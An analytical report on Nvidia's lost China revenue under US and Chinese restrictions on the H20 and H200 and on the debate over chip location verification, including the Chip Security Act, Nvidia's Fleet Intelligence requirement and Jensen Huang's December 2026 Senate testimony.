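In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its main conditions. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and buyers had to follow compliance procedures. Because the chips had to enter the United States before going to China, they incurred a 25% tariff. Nvidia says it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers.

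The United States granted licences for small quantities from February, but the Chinese government again restricted the sales. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments in the first half of its financial year. In the quarter to July 2026, its licensed shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $890 million.

Sales then rose. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, a Reuters report in The Standard, Washington had approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If all 10 buyers had received that many, the chips would have cost $2.5 billion at an assumed price of $25,000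 each, which is consistent with Nvidia's sales figure.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At the same price, these would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales that quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold or the count is too high, so $15 billion is a poor measure of lost revenue. It is clearer that China's refusals reduced sales than by how much. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

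On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped selling some AI data centre chips. Kress, by then interim chief executive, did not give a reason. A day earlier, the US government had introduced new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, and Huang's departure the previous week had brought more scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators that it put compliance first. Nobody outside the company knows whether that is right, but nothing Nvidia said linked the halt to Chinese fears of trackers.

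By 4 December 2026 Huang had returned as chief executive and the US position was hardening. Eastland reported that Congress was preparing to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, alongside the Chip Security Act. Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. Nvidia can still sell gaming and workstation chips there.

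### Nvidia's China revenue by quarter

Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong fell most sharply before the CAC's summons. The table combines figures from Nvidia's quarterly and annual filings with the $2.97 billion that OpenCapital's *China (including Hong Kong)* lists for the quarter to October 2025. The figures for the quarters to April 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 come from subtracting the other quarters from totals for longer periods.

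| Quarter ending | China revenue | Sales of restricted chips and main events |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $9.66 billion | $4.6 billion of H20 sales; US licence requirement on 9 April |
| July 2025 | $3.99 billion | No H20 sales to China; US reversal in mid-July |
| October 2025 | $2.97 billion | CAC summons on 31 July; about $50 million of H20 sales |
| January 2026 | $3.06 billion | US decision to allow H200 sales |
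| April 2026 | $4.55 billion | First H200 licences in February |
| July 2026 | $7.88 billion | Licensed Hopper sales below $0.89 billion |

China revenue fell by $5.67 billion between the first two quarters, the second of which ended on 27 July 2025, four days before the summons. The loss of H20 sales explains most of this fall. Revenue fell by another $1 billion in the quarter after the summons, but Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the previous quarter, so this drop must have come from other products. It might reflect wider caution about Nvidia or ordinary changes in the timing of orders. The table doesn't show the H20 sales that Nvidia failed to make after the summons, because H20 revenue from China was already zero.

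Nvidia's China revenue then more than doubled between the quarter ending in October 2025 and the quarter ending in July 2026, with licensed data-centre chips contributing little. Chinese companies were evidently still willing to buy many Nvidia products after a year of official warnings. Some of those products may have ended up outside China, because Nvidia classifies sales by the buyer's headquarters, and a computer maker headquartered in China can buy chips for machines it sells abroad.

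Older figures can be misleading beside these because Nvidia changed how it assigns sales to countries. Another report by Fortune (2025) gave China revenue for the quarter to July 2025 as $2.8 billion, based on customers' billing locations. Nvidia's *Segment Information* explains that the company switched to the location of customers' headquarters in the following quarter. Comparing the old $2.8 billion with the new $2.97 billion would suggest that revenue rose after the summons, but on a consistent basis it fell by a quarter. The change probably also explains why H20s made up 80% of China revenue in the Deutsche Welle report but just under half on the headquarters basis in the quarter to April 2025.

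Over the whole financial year to January 2026, China revenue fell 21%, from $25.0 billion to $19.7 billion, while Nvidia's total revenue rose 65%.

### A third of the market or practically none

Huang has described Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market as practically zero. But Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that the market research firm IDC estimated Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators (specialised chips for training or running AI models) in China in the first half of 2026, or 34% of the total. That was 44% fewer than a year earlier, when Nvidia must have shipped about 1.2 million, or nearly two-thirds of the market.

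Much of the disagreement is probably about which chips to count. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it included, or whether it counted smuggled advanced chips. Licensed Hopper chips can account for only a small part of the 678,000. At $25,000 each, sales of less than $890 million in the quarter to July would amount to fewer than 36,000 chips. The rest could include smuggled chips and less powerful workstation chips that need no licence. Smuggling would add about 110,000 chips in six months if it continued at the rate of 450,000 over two years, which is one of the higher estimates.

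Nvidia's revenue also suggests that many of the 678,000 units were cheap or came through other channels. At $25,000 each they would have cost about $17 billion, but Nvidia's revenue from all Chinese customers in the six months to 26 July was only $12.4 billion, including gaming chips and other products. Nvidia's share of units therefore overstates its share of spending if its Chinese rivals sold more expensive chips, and understates it if they sold cheaper ones. IDC's unit count doesn't show which was the case.

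Huang's description fits the narrower market for powerful data-centre chips that Nvidia sells openly. In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia said more carefully that it was "effectively foreclosed" from competing in data-centre computing in China. Even in that market, "practically zero" is accurate for the quarter to October 2025, when Nvidia sold $50 million of H20s, and for the forecast it gave in November 2026, but not for the quarter in between, when it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products. At $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, or nearly a tenth of an average quarter's shipments in IDC's data.

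Kress attributed the $2.4 billion to licensed Hopper products. It is not Nvidia's total revenue from China, and it may not all have come from H200s. Some news reports described it as H200 sales, but Nvidia did not say how much came from each model. It was about 2% of the company's revenue that quarter.

### Other reasons for the lost sales

US controls are the clearest cause of the lost sales. They stopped H20 sales in April 2025, led directly to the $4.5 billion charge and prevented the $2.5 billion of shipments. In May, two months before the CAC summoned Nvidia, the company's management warned that it could lose a Chinese market worth $50 billion because of these controls. Huang has since used the same figure to argue that Washington forced Nvidia to give up the market to Huawei. The figure covers the whole opportunity, including sales that Chinese rivals might win in any case, so it is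 not an estimate of what trackers might cost.

US rules continued to limit Nvidia's business in China after Washington allowed sales again. Licences covered specific customers and small quantities of H200s, and the 25% tariff reduced Nvidia's profit on each chip. The United States also still banned sales of newer chips, which Chinese buyers would presumably have preferred.

**China's support for domestic chips** is the main alternative explanation for the losses after July 2025. Beijing promotes local chips and requires companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington permits. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. A government building up its own chip industry has a reason to limit imports whether or not they contain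 trackers. But Huawei's growth is partly a result of the restrictions as well as a reason for them, because customers who couldn't get Nvidia chips had to buy other ones.

**Remarks by US officials** may have made the H20 less acceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly described it as a "fourth-generation" chip that was not advanced, and said selling it could limit Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply afterwards, and that China's Ministry of Commerce denied having asked for the ban to end. In August, Trump called the chip "obsolete". These remarks gave Chinese officials a reason to refuse the H20 even if they believed Nvidia's claims about its security, and gave Chinese companies reason to think that the chip was second-rate and that buying it would serve American policy.

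**Bargaining** is a plausible explanation but harder to document. China and the United States were holding trade talks when the CAC summoned Nvidia, and Beijing could offer or withhold access to the Chinese market. On 15 September 2025, Chinese competition regulators published a preliminary finding against Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. They objected that Nvidia had supplied degraded products to China, which it had done to comply with US export controls. Two Chinese regulators had acted against Nvidia within seven weeks, on unrelated legal grounds. This looks like pressure on Nvidia or Washington, although both agencies could have had separate concerns.

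Security fears fit some of the evidence well. The CAC mentioned location and remote shutdown, and the later guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, where a hidden function would do the most damage. A government concerned only with helping Huawei would have less reason to single out those uses. But the guidance could reflect general distrust of American hardware rather than fear of a tracker in particular. The Ministry of State Security warned mostly about manufacturers collecting data, which ping-based verification would not do.

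China's treatment of the H200 makes security fears less convincing as the main cause. If Beijing seriously believed that Nvidia's chips could report their location or shut down on command, it would have had at least as much reason to reject the H200, especially since US rules required every unit to go through American testing before delivery. But it allowed several internet companies to obtain thousands of them. This looks more like rationing than a security ban, although officials may have thought the risk acceptable for private companies but not for the state. Reuters linked the import restrictions to Beijing's aim of reducing its dependence on US technology.

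Most of the loss in China also appears to have been market-access cost rather than trust cost. Nvidia's order for 300,000 H20s and the later purchases of H200s suggest that customers wanted the chips but officials obstructed sales. Smuggling is further evidence of demand, because a buyer who pays an intermediary for a prohibited chip accepts more uncertainty about its origin and condition than one who buys directly from Nvidia. Some private companies may have shared the CAC's concerns, but this is difficult to determine because a company that had received an official notice would probably have avoided the H20 whatever it believed.

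### The Micron comparison

China had already restricted a US chipmaker on security grounds in a case that involved no governance feature. On 31 March 2023, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the memory-chip maker Micron, saying it wanted to protect the supply chain of critical infrastructure from possible product vulnerabilities. On 21 May, it ruled that Micron had failed the review.

According to Geopolitechs, some operators of critical infrastructure had to cut ties with Micron and remove its products from their supply chains. Companies that the ruling didn't cover also became much more cautious, and Micron's revenue in China fell significantly. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, raised the dispute with the Chinese government.

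Micron's experience shows that China can exclude an American chip even when no one has proposed a tracker for it, which weakens any argument that Nvidia would have kept its H20 sales if Congress had never considered location verification. The restriction on Micron applied to one group of buyers, but it also affected companies that were still free to buy its chips. Nvidia could have lost private customers in the same way after a notice aimed mainly at government work.

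But the cases aren't directly comparable. Micron went through a formal review and received a ruling, while Nvidia faced a summons followed by informal guidance. The CAC also made US location-verification proposals a central part of its complaint against Nvidia, which Geopolitechs considered the most notable difference from earlier cases. Even if the proposals were only a pretext, a convenient pretext might make a restriction come sooner or apply more widely. Chinese regulators don't act on every complaint. A cybersecurity association with official backing called for a review of Intel, but the government had taken no substantial action by the time of Nvidia's summons.

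### How much of the loss fear of trackers could explain

Fear of trackers can't explain the $4.5 billion H20 charge, the $2.5 billion of shipments that Nvidia could not make in April 2025 or the roughly $4 billion fall in H20 sales the following quarter, because all three came before the CAC summoned Nvidia. Nvidia might have recovered part of the written-off stock's value by selling it later in the year, but any such sales belong to the period after the summons and should be counted only once.

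For the quarter to October 2025, the most that fear of trackers could explain is the gap between Kress's range of $2 billion to $5 billion and the $50 million that Nvidia actually sold. How much of this to attribute to the fear depends on what Chinese officials would have done without it:

loss due to fear of trackers = blocked sales × probability that the sales would have gone ahead without the fear

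If China would have blocked the H20 anyway to protect domestic chipmakers or put pressure on Washington, the probability is zero and so is the loss. If the CAC's stated concern was the only obstacle, the probability is 100% and the loss is nearly $5 billion at the top of Kress's range. For illustration, blocked sales of $3.5 billion and a 20% probability would mean a loss of $700 million.

The lost sales should not be divided equally among the possible causes, because more than one cause may have been enough to block them. Suppose either industrial policy or fear of trackers alone would have led Beijing to refuse the H20. Removing the fear would then have recovered no sales, even if the fear was sincere. The probability in the formula should therefore be the chance that the sales would have happened without that fear, not the chance that the CAC was sincere.

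Market-access cost is lost profit, so the cost of making the chips would normally be subtracted from these revenue figures. But most of the H20s were already in stock and Nvidia had written off their cost, so almost all the revenue would have been extra profit before tax. If the US government had taken its 15% share, the range of $2 billion to $5 billion would fall to $1.7 billion to about $4.3 billion. Any of the stock that Nvidia sold outside China would reduce the lost profit further.

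The upper limit is higher over a longer period. At the earlier rate of $4.6 billion a quarter, H20 sales would have totaled $9.2 billion over the two quarters to January 2026. This figure assumes that demand would have stayed at its early 2025 level despite stronger Chinese rivals, which is generous to Nvidia, and that only fear of trackers prevented the sales.

There isn't enough information to calculate a similar limit for the H200. Nvidia has not said how many it could have sold if Beijing had approved every licensed purchase, and the available reporting attributes the restrictions to self-reliance. Later losses are even harder to link to trackers because Nvidia itself decided to stop shipping in November 2026.

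The lower part of the range is more plausible. China restricted Micron without any proposal for trackers, and it kept restricting Nvidia when the product changed from the H20 to the H200. It also allowed some private companies to buy H200s, which is hard to reconcile with a strong fear that the chips were unsafe. It would still be too confident to conclude that the US proposals contributed nothing, because the CAC named them and Nvidia's orders disappeared within weeks. The proposals may have led China to impose the restrictions sooner or helped officials justify them to companies that wanted the chips.

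Whatever the proposals cost Nvidia in 2025, a law requiring location verification would not necessarily cost it the same amount again. The additional cost from lost access to China could be small while both governments keep the data-centre market closed, because there are few sales left to lose. It could become large if they reopened the market and Beijing then treated location verification as a reason to refuse American chips.

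## What chip companies said and what they did

Chip companies and their trade associations have warned that governance features would make chips less secure and send customers to Chinese suppliers. They know the products and the buyers better than almost anyone, but they also profit from some of the sales that a location check could stop. Nvidia campaigned against built-in controls in 2025, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that verifies where their chips are. Political pressure explains the timing of this reversal better than any new evidence about customers does. No chip company appears to have published an estimate of the sales it expects to lose.

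### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

In August 2025, a few days after the CAC summoned Nvidia, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post came out in English and Chinese at the same time, according to Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Urges US Lawmakers to Drop Absurd Chip-Tracking Mandates amid Chinese Scrutiny*, so Reber was presumably writing for Chinese officials and customers as well as for Washington.

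His main security argument is that a remote kill switch would be a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of safeguards, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. A kill switch would bypass those layers. Anyone who stole the key that authorises the shutdown command, or found a flaw in the code that checks it, might be able to disable every chip that obeys the command. Nvidia's processors run in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so such an attack could do serious damage.

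Reber also objects that a built-in control takes decisions away from the chip's owner. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. In his view, phone functions such as remote wiping are different because they are optional software that the user controls.

The post's commercial argument is much shorter. Reber warns that kill switches and backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and cites the Clipper chip as a precedent, but he gives no evidence about Nvidia's current customers.

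These are good arguments against a kill switch, but the post never mentions location verification, which was what Congress was considering. Export Compliance Daily (2025) pointed out that week that the bill would require location checks but not kill switches. According to the website Freedom Bunker, Reuters still reported the post as an appeal to Washington against location verification.

The single-point-of-failure argument is weaker for a ping. An attacker who took over the landmark servers could learn roughly where chips were or falsify the records, but could not turn the chips off without also finding a flaw in the chips' own software. The consent argument applies better, because if a government requires a location function, the owner has no choice about it, whether it is in hardware or software.

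*Separating Fact From Fiction*, a point-by-point reply to critics by supporters of the Chip Security Act, uses Reber's own distinction against him, arguing that location software could not be a hardware backdoor because the chip's owner could see and control it. It also quotes the bill's clause on kill switches, but wrongly claims that the clause forbids them. The clause does rebut the charge that the bill mandates a kill switch, but it wouldn't reassure a customer who worries that a later bill will.

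### Whether a location check would make chips less secure

A feature can reduce sales because it creates a real vulnerability or because customers believe it does. The two are easy to confuse in company statements, but they need different evidence. Security researchers can test for a vulnerability, but only buyers' behaviour can show whether the belief affects sales.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in more detail that the location function would create a real vulnerability. Chipmakers would sell the same products in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the function could learn where governments, armed forces and critical industries keep their chips. The attacker might also use the function to gain access and disrupt the chips or shut them down. Old chips could keep the flaw after the law or the technology had changed, adding work for security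 teams that already struggle with ageing equipment.

Supporters of location checks reply that the chips already do most of what is needed. Modern data-centre processors support remote attestation, in which a chip uses its built-in key to sign a statement of its identity and configuration, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. Nvidia sells this as a security feature, and large cloud companies use it to confirm that nobody has tampered with their systems. A ping-based location check would also time this kind of exchange.

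This reduces the security risk but doesn't remove it. *Separating Fact From Fiction* reasonably says that a software update would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, but attackers often exploit software flaws too. The program that answers the pings and the database that stores the results would both be new targets. A stolen database would reveal less than the Center suggests, because such checks have a median accuracy of about 60 miles, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A military customer might still object to a record of how many chips it has in each region.

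The Center warns that extra components, power consumption and processing would slow chips down, and that even a slight slowdown matters at scale. A new hardware function could have this effect, but a ping is less likely to because it is a short message. Even if a chip stopped all other work for a full second each day to answer a ping, it would lose about 0.001% of its time.

The Center shows how a badly built location function could help an attacker, but it doesn't describe a working attack on one. A function that reuses attestation, can't change how the chip operates and undergoes independent testing would probably add little risk. A kill switch would add far more, because it is designed to disable the chip, which is what an attacker would most like to do.

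### Whether customers would believe it

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, argues mainly about how a tracking mandate would be perceived. Mike Flynn of ITI wrote *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* for DQ India shortly before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the bill in March 2026. He says a mandate would make it look as if Washington was tightening its control over American AI products. Chinese companies could then advertise their own chips as free of tracking, he argues, and US allies would have to choose between better performance and what they might see as better privacy.

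Flynn says that allies are already raising concerns about American technology, and that some have banned government use of certain US software or want to replace it with open-source alternatives. But he calls their concerns unfounded. He is therefore predicting a loss of trust that could happen even if every security objection to location verification is wrong.

Suppose a location function is secure, but customers who would have bought 2,000 chips go elsewhere because they think it isn't. At a profit of $12,500 per chip, the seller loses $25 million. If the function instead has a serious flaw that nobody has noticed, the seller loses no sales until someone finds it. Better engineering would fix the flaw but might do nothing to reduce customers' distrust, which calls for published code, outside audits and contracts that limit what the seller may do.

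Flynn's most specific worry is the bill's reference to "workload verification methods", which would check what tasks a chip is running. The version he discussed only raised the possibility of requiring them, but he argues that even this would alarm foreign governments and companies. He is probably right that it would alarm them more than a location check. Many customers would accept a supplier knowing which country their chips are in, but knowledge of their computations could expose trade secrets or government work. Export Compliance Daily reported a similar concern in 2025, when some technology policy experts said that location tracking would make customers worry about privacy and might lead to more intrusive functions.

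*Separating Fact From Fiction* says the privacy concern is misplaced because chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as each processor's power consumption, which can show when a company is training an AI model. It adds that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This second argument is weaker because the bill's latest published text would let the Commerce Secretary record where each exported product is and who uses it. A foreign customer therefore couldn't assume that the data would stay with Nvidia.

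ITI's prediction about Chinese suppliers also needs some qualification. Supporters of the bill say China can't yet make enough chips to meet world demand, which limits how many customers could switch soon. A buyer who distrusts Washington might also distrust Beijing just as much. Flynn accepts that companies can have "valid commercial reasons" to verify location, but objects to the government requiring it. His case is weaker because he doesn't name customers who have refused a chip for this reason or estimate how many would.

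The industry's warnings may affect what customers believe. Nvidia's lobbyists told congressional committee staff that location tracking would create cyber vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker's account of a report by the news site Semafor. Customers who heard this would have good reason to take it seriously, because Nvidia designs the chips. If a company warns about such a function and later requires it, the company has to overcome doubts it helped create.

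### Whether Nvidia could locate its chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, saying its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae, citing *MIT Technology Review*. Trade associations have also asked for proof that the technology works on a global scale, and have noted that many data centres aren't connected to outside networks, so their chips couldn't answer a ping.

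The bill's supporters have a good answer to the objection about isolated data centres, because the bill also accepts audits and attestations. They call the demand for global proof a Catch-22 because the associations oppose using the technology and then cite the lack of use as evidence that it won't work. Testing before a worldwide requirement is reasonable, but the need for it is a reason to introduce the checks gradually rather than reject them.

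Nvidia was more categorical in private, according to its critics. Former congressional staffers told Semafor that in 2025 the company said it could not meet a provision requiring chipmakers to be able to locate their chips. Nvidia reportedly argued that this would take entirely new technology, which smugglers could easily fool. According to Freedom Bunker, one former staffer said that a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

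Representative Bill Foster gave *MIT Technology Review* a different account. He said Nvidia's representatives had stated in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster is a co-sponsor of the bill, and some of Semafor's sources worked on it, so neither account is disinterested.

Location checks did not require entirely new technology, despite the claim that they would. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology already existed. Two months later, the Foundation for American Innovation reported that a small team of generalist software engineers had built a prototype for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks. *Separating Fact From Fiction* quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".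 Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built such software, and Freedom Bunker says the company had been demonstrating it privately for months.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that a location is easy to spoof if the device reports it or someone infers it from the layout of the network. It criticises signal-timing methods instead for being complex and often unable to pinpoint a chip, but export enforcement mostly needs to know which country the chip is in. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to steal its key or have another device answer in its place. The bill's sponsors accept that "no tool is foolproof" in a March 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton.

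Nvidia could also have meant that it couldn't locate a chip whose owner was trying to hide it, which is much harder than locating one for a customer who cooperates. That reading would make its reported statements less misleading, but the staffers don't remember the company making that distinction. One of them accused Nvidia of lying to Congress.

If Nvidia exaggerated the technical obstacles, its warnings about customers deserve more scepticism too. The warnings could still be right, because a company that sincerely expected a location requirement to reduce its sales, but could not prove it, would have a motive to tell legislators that the requirement was impossible.

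### Fleet Intelligence and the November 2026 requirement

Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring data-centre chips, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install a small open-source program on their servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program collects operating data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, but cannot change anything. Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It uses cryptographic attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so a report from a Hopper chip such as the H200 gives less assurance about which chip produced it.

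At first Nvidia did not promote its free Fleet Intelligence software as an enforcement tool. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether that would help against smuggling. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that a company blog post in May promoted three other uses: seeing all of a customer's chips worldwide, monitoring their health and verifying their integrity.

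The design answers several of the objections in Reber's post. The program only reads data, so it is not a kill switch, and outsiders can inspect its code. They can't inspect Nvidia's cloud service in the same way, and customers still have to trust Nvidia with the data the program sends there.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia would also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The company said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

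The new policy requires these customers to use Fleet Intelligence, whereas Reber had defended software that customers chose and controlled. A neocloud can still refuse, but presumably at the risk of losing its supply of Nvidia chips. Nvidia has not changed its position on kill switches, and a seller's requirement is still different from a law. But Nvidia has accepted that some customers must prove where their chips are, which was the main aim of the Chip Security Act.

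Nvidia did not say in its announcement when the requirement would start or exactly how it would establish a chip's location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for customers who fail to comply. If Nvidia rarely enforced the requirement, it would lose few sales but also stop little smuggling.

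The figure of 100,000 chips is small relative to Nvidia's sales. Freedom Bunker cites Malaysian trade records that value 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors at about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. At that price, 100,000 chips would be worth $4.5 billion, about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that Nvidia did not say how many chips the new requirement would apply to, so the share the tool already covers is unknown.

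Those chips show that some customers will run the software voluntarily. But the early customers probably wanted fleet monitoring and didn't mind sharing the data. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how a foreign government agency or a company with sensitive work would react, since either may object much more strongly to location reporting.

A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. Nvidia said in the same announcement that it would apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide. If neoclouds buy fewer chips in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell whether they disliked the location checks, the restrictions on their own customers or the slower licensing.

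### What Huang told the Senate

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, three days after the announcement. In his most important concession, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026).

Nvidia had previously minimised the problem. In May 2025, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". As recently as October 2026, the company told *MIT Technology Review* that the diversion found by the authorities and the media was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already had. The May 2025 statement contradicts Huang's testimony, unless Nvidia learned of the diversion later. The October 2026 statement doesn't strictly contradict it, because diverted chips could be few compared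 with China's existing capacity and still numerous enough to justify a location check.

Huang blamed the smuggling on a supply chain with too many intermediaries for Nvidia to track its chips to the final buyer. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chips leak out "from our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. His explanation is a plausible defence of the company's past conduct, but it is also one of the best arguments for a check that doesn't depend on every reseller being honest.

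Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating for possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after it blocked some inspections. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Bloomberg found in the Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported the 17,544 GB300s that November, so it evidently still got Nvidia chips after direct sales ended.

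The case shows a limit of Fleet Intelligence, because a customer that won't admit an inspector could also remove a monitoring program from its servers. Nvidia would know that the chips had stopped reporting, but its main sanction would be to stop supplying the customer, which might be able to buy elsewhere.

Lawmakers also doubted that Nvidia had taken compliance seriously. The House interviewed Huang and Teter separately that week. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had told them Teter was in charge of export compliance, but Teter had said he wasn't really in charge of it. Meeks concluded that nobody was in charge, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had a team working to keep its technology from bad actors. His statement and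 Meeks's conclusion could both be true. Nvidia had just created the post of chief compliance officer but had not yet filled it.

The Chip Security Act would accept attestations from companies as an alternative to pings. But Freedom Bunker cites a Bloomberg report that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. If that is correct, officials have less reason to rely on Nvidia's word and more reason to demand a technical check, which some foreign customers may like less than an attestation.

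In his opening statement to the Senate committee, Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that he cited the new software requirement as a step Nvidia had taken. In August 2025 Nvidia had said publicly that government-imposed controls would harm American technology, but now its chief executive was presenting a mandatory tracking tool as evidence of good faith.

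### Why Nvidia changed course

One possible explanation is that Nvidia never expected location checks to cost it much, or learned from Fleet Intelligence that they wouldn't. Foster's account of the private assurances fits this, as does the fact that Nvidia built the software and found customers for it before facing serious pressure to require it. Nvidia would probably have been slower to extend the tool if the first users had complained or cancelled orders. But none of this evidence covers customers who were unwilling to install it, and how much trust Nvidia would lose depends on them.

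Political pressure is a better explanation for the timing. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported. Congressional leaders were trying to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. Nvidia announced the requirement the day before Huang's closed-door interview with House members. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* suggested it could ease some of the lawmakers' concerns.

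Under this much pressure, a company may accept a feature that it expects to be expensive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia believed a new restriction would cost it $10 billion in profit, and that requiring Fleet Intelligence would reduce the chance of that restriction by 10 percentage points. The requirement would then be worth $1 billion to Nvidia, so it would make sense even if the company expected to lose $900 million from customers who refused the software. Nvidia's decision therefore suggests that it thought refusing would cost more, but an analyst can't conclude from it that the trust cost is low.

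The remote-access rules are an example. In July 2026, Nvidia said that the proposal to restrict shipments to Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business". In November it said it would implement the new rules worldwide, and it backed legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. It had not announced that it now expected a smaller impact.

Customers may also trust a seller's tool more than a government's. Flynn's article depends on this distinction, since he objects to a mandate but not to companies verifying location for their own reasons. Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping its customers' data safe, and a customer can negotiate with a supplier more easily than with the US Congress. Fleet Intelligence is also useful to data-centre operators, so a customer gets something in return for sharing its location.

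This explanation was more convincing while the tool was optional. Nvidia now describes it as a way to prepare for audits by BIS, and a foreign customer may see little difference between a requirement the US government imposes and one an American company adopts to satisfy it. The distinction would matter more if Nvidia promised to give officials location data only in defined circumstances, or let an independent body run the servers.

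The explanations are compatible. Nvidia probably had evidence that many customers would tolerate the software, and political pressure then made it worthwhile to impose the software on others whose reactions were less certain. Nvidia's choice of customers supports this reading. Washington worries most about diversion at non-US neoclouds, and many of them depend on Nvidia's chips for their whole business. Nvidia did not extend the requirement to every foreign buyer, although it did not say why.

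### No company figure for lost sales

The largest number in the debate comes from Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, which says the push for tighter rules could cost Nvidia and other semiconductor companies billions of dollars in revenue. The article gives no source or calculation. The figure covers three measures together, including limits on selling AI chips to China and on allied countries' exports of chipmaking equipment, so it can't serve as an estimate for location verification. In the same article, industry executives say the measures would have a chilling effect on any export deal, particularly if tracking became mandatory, but they don't say how many deals would be affected or how large those deals are.

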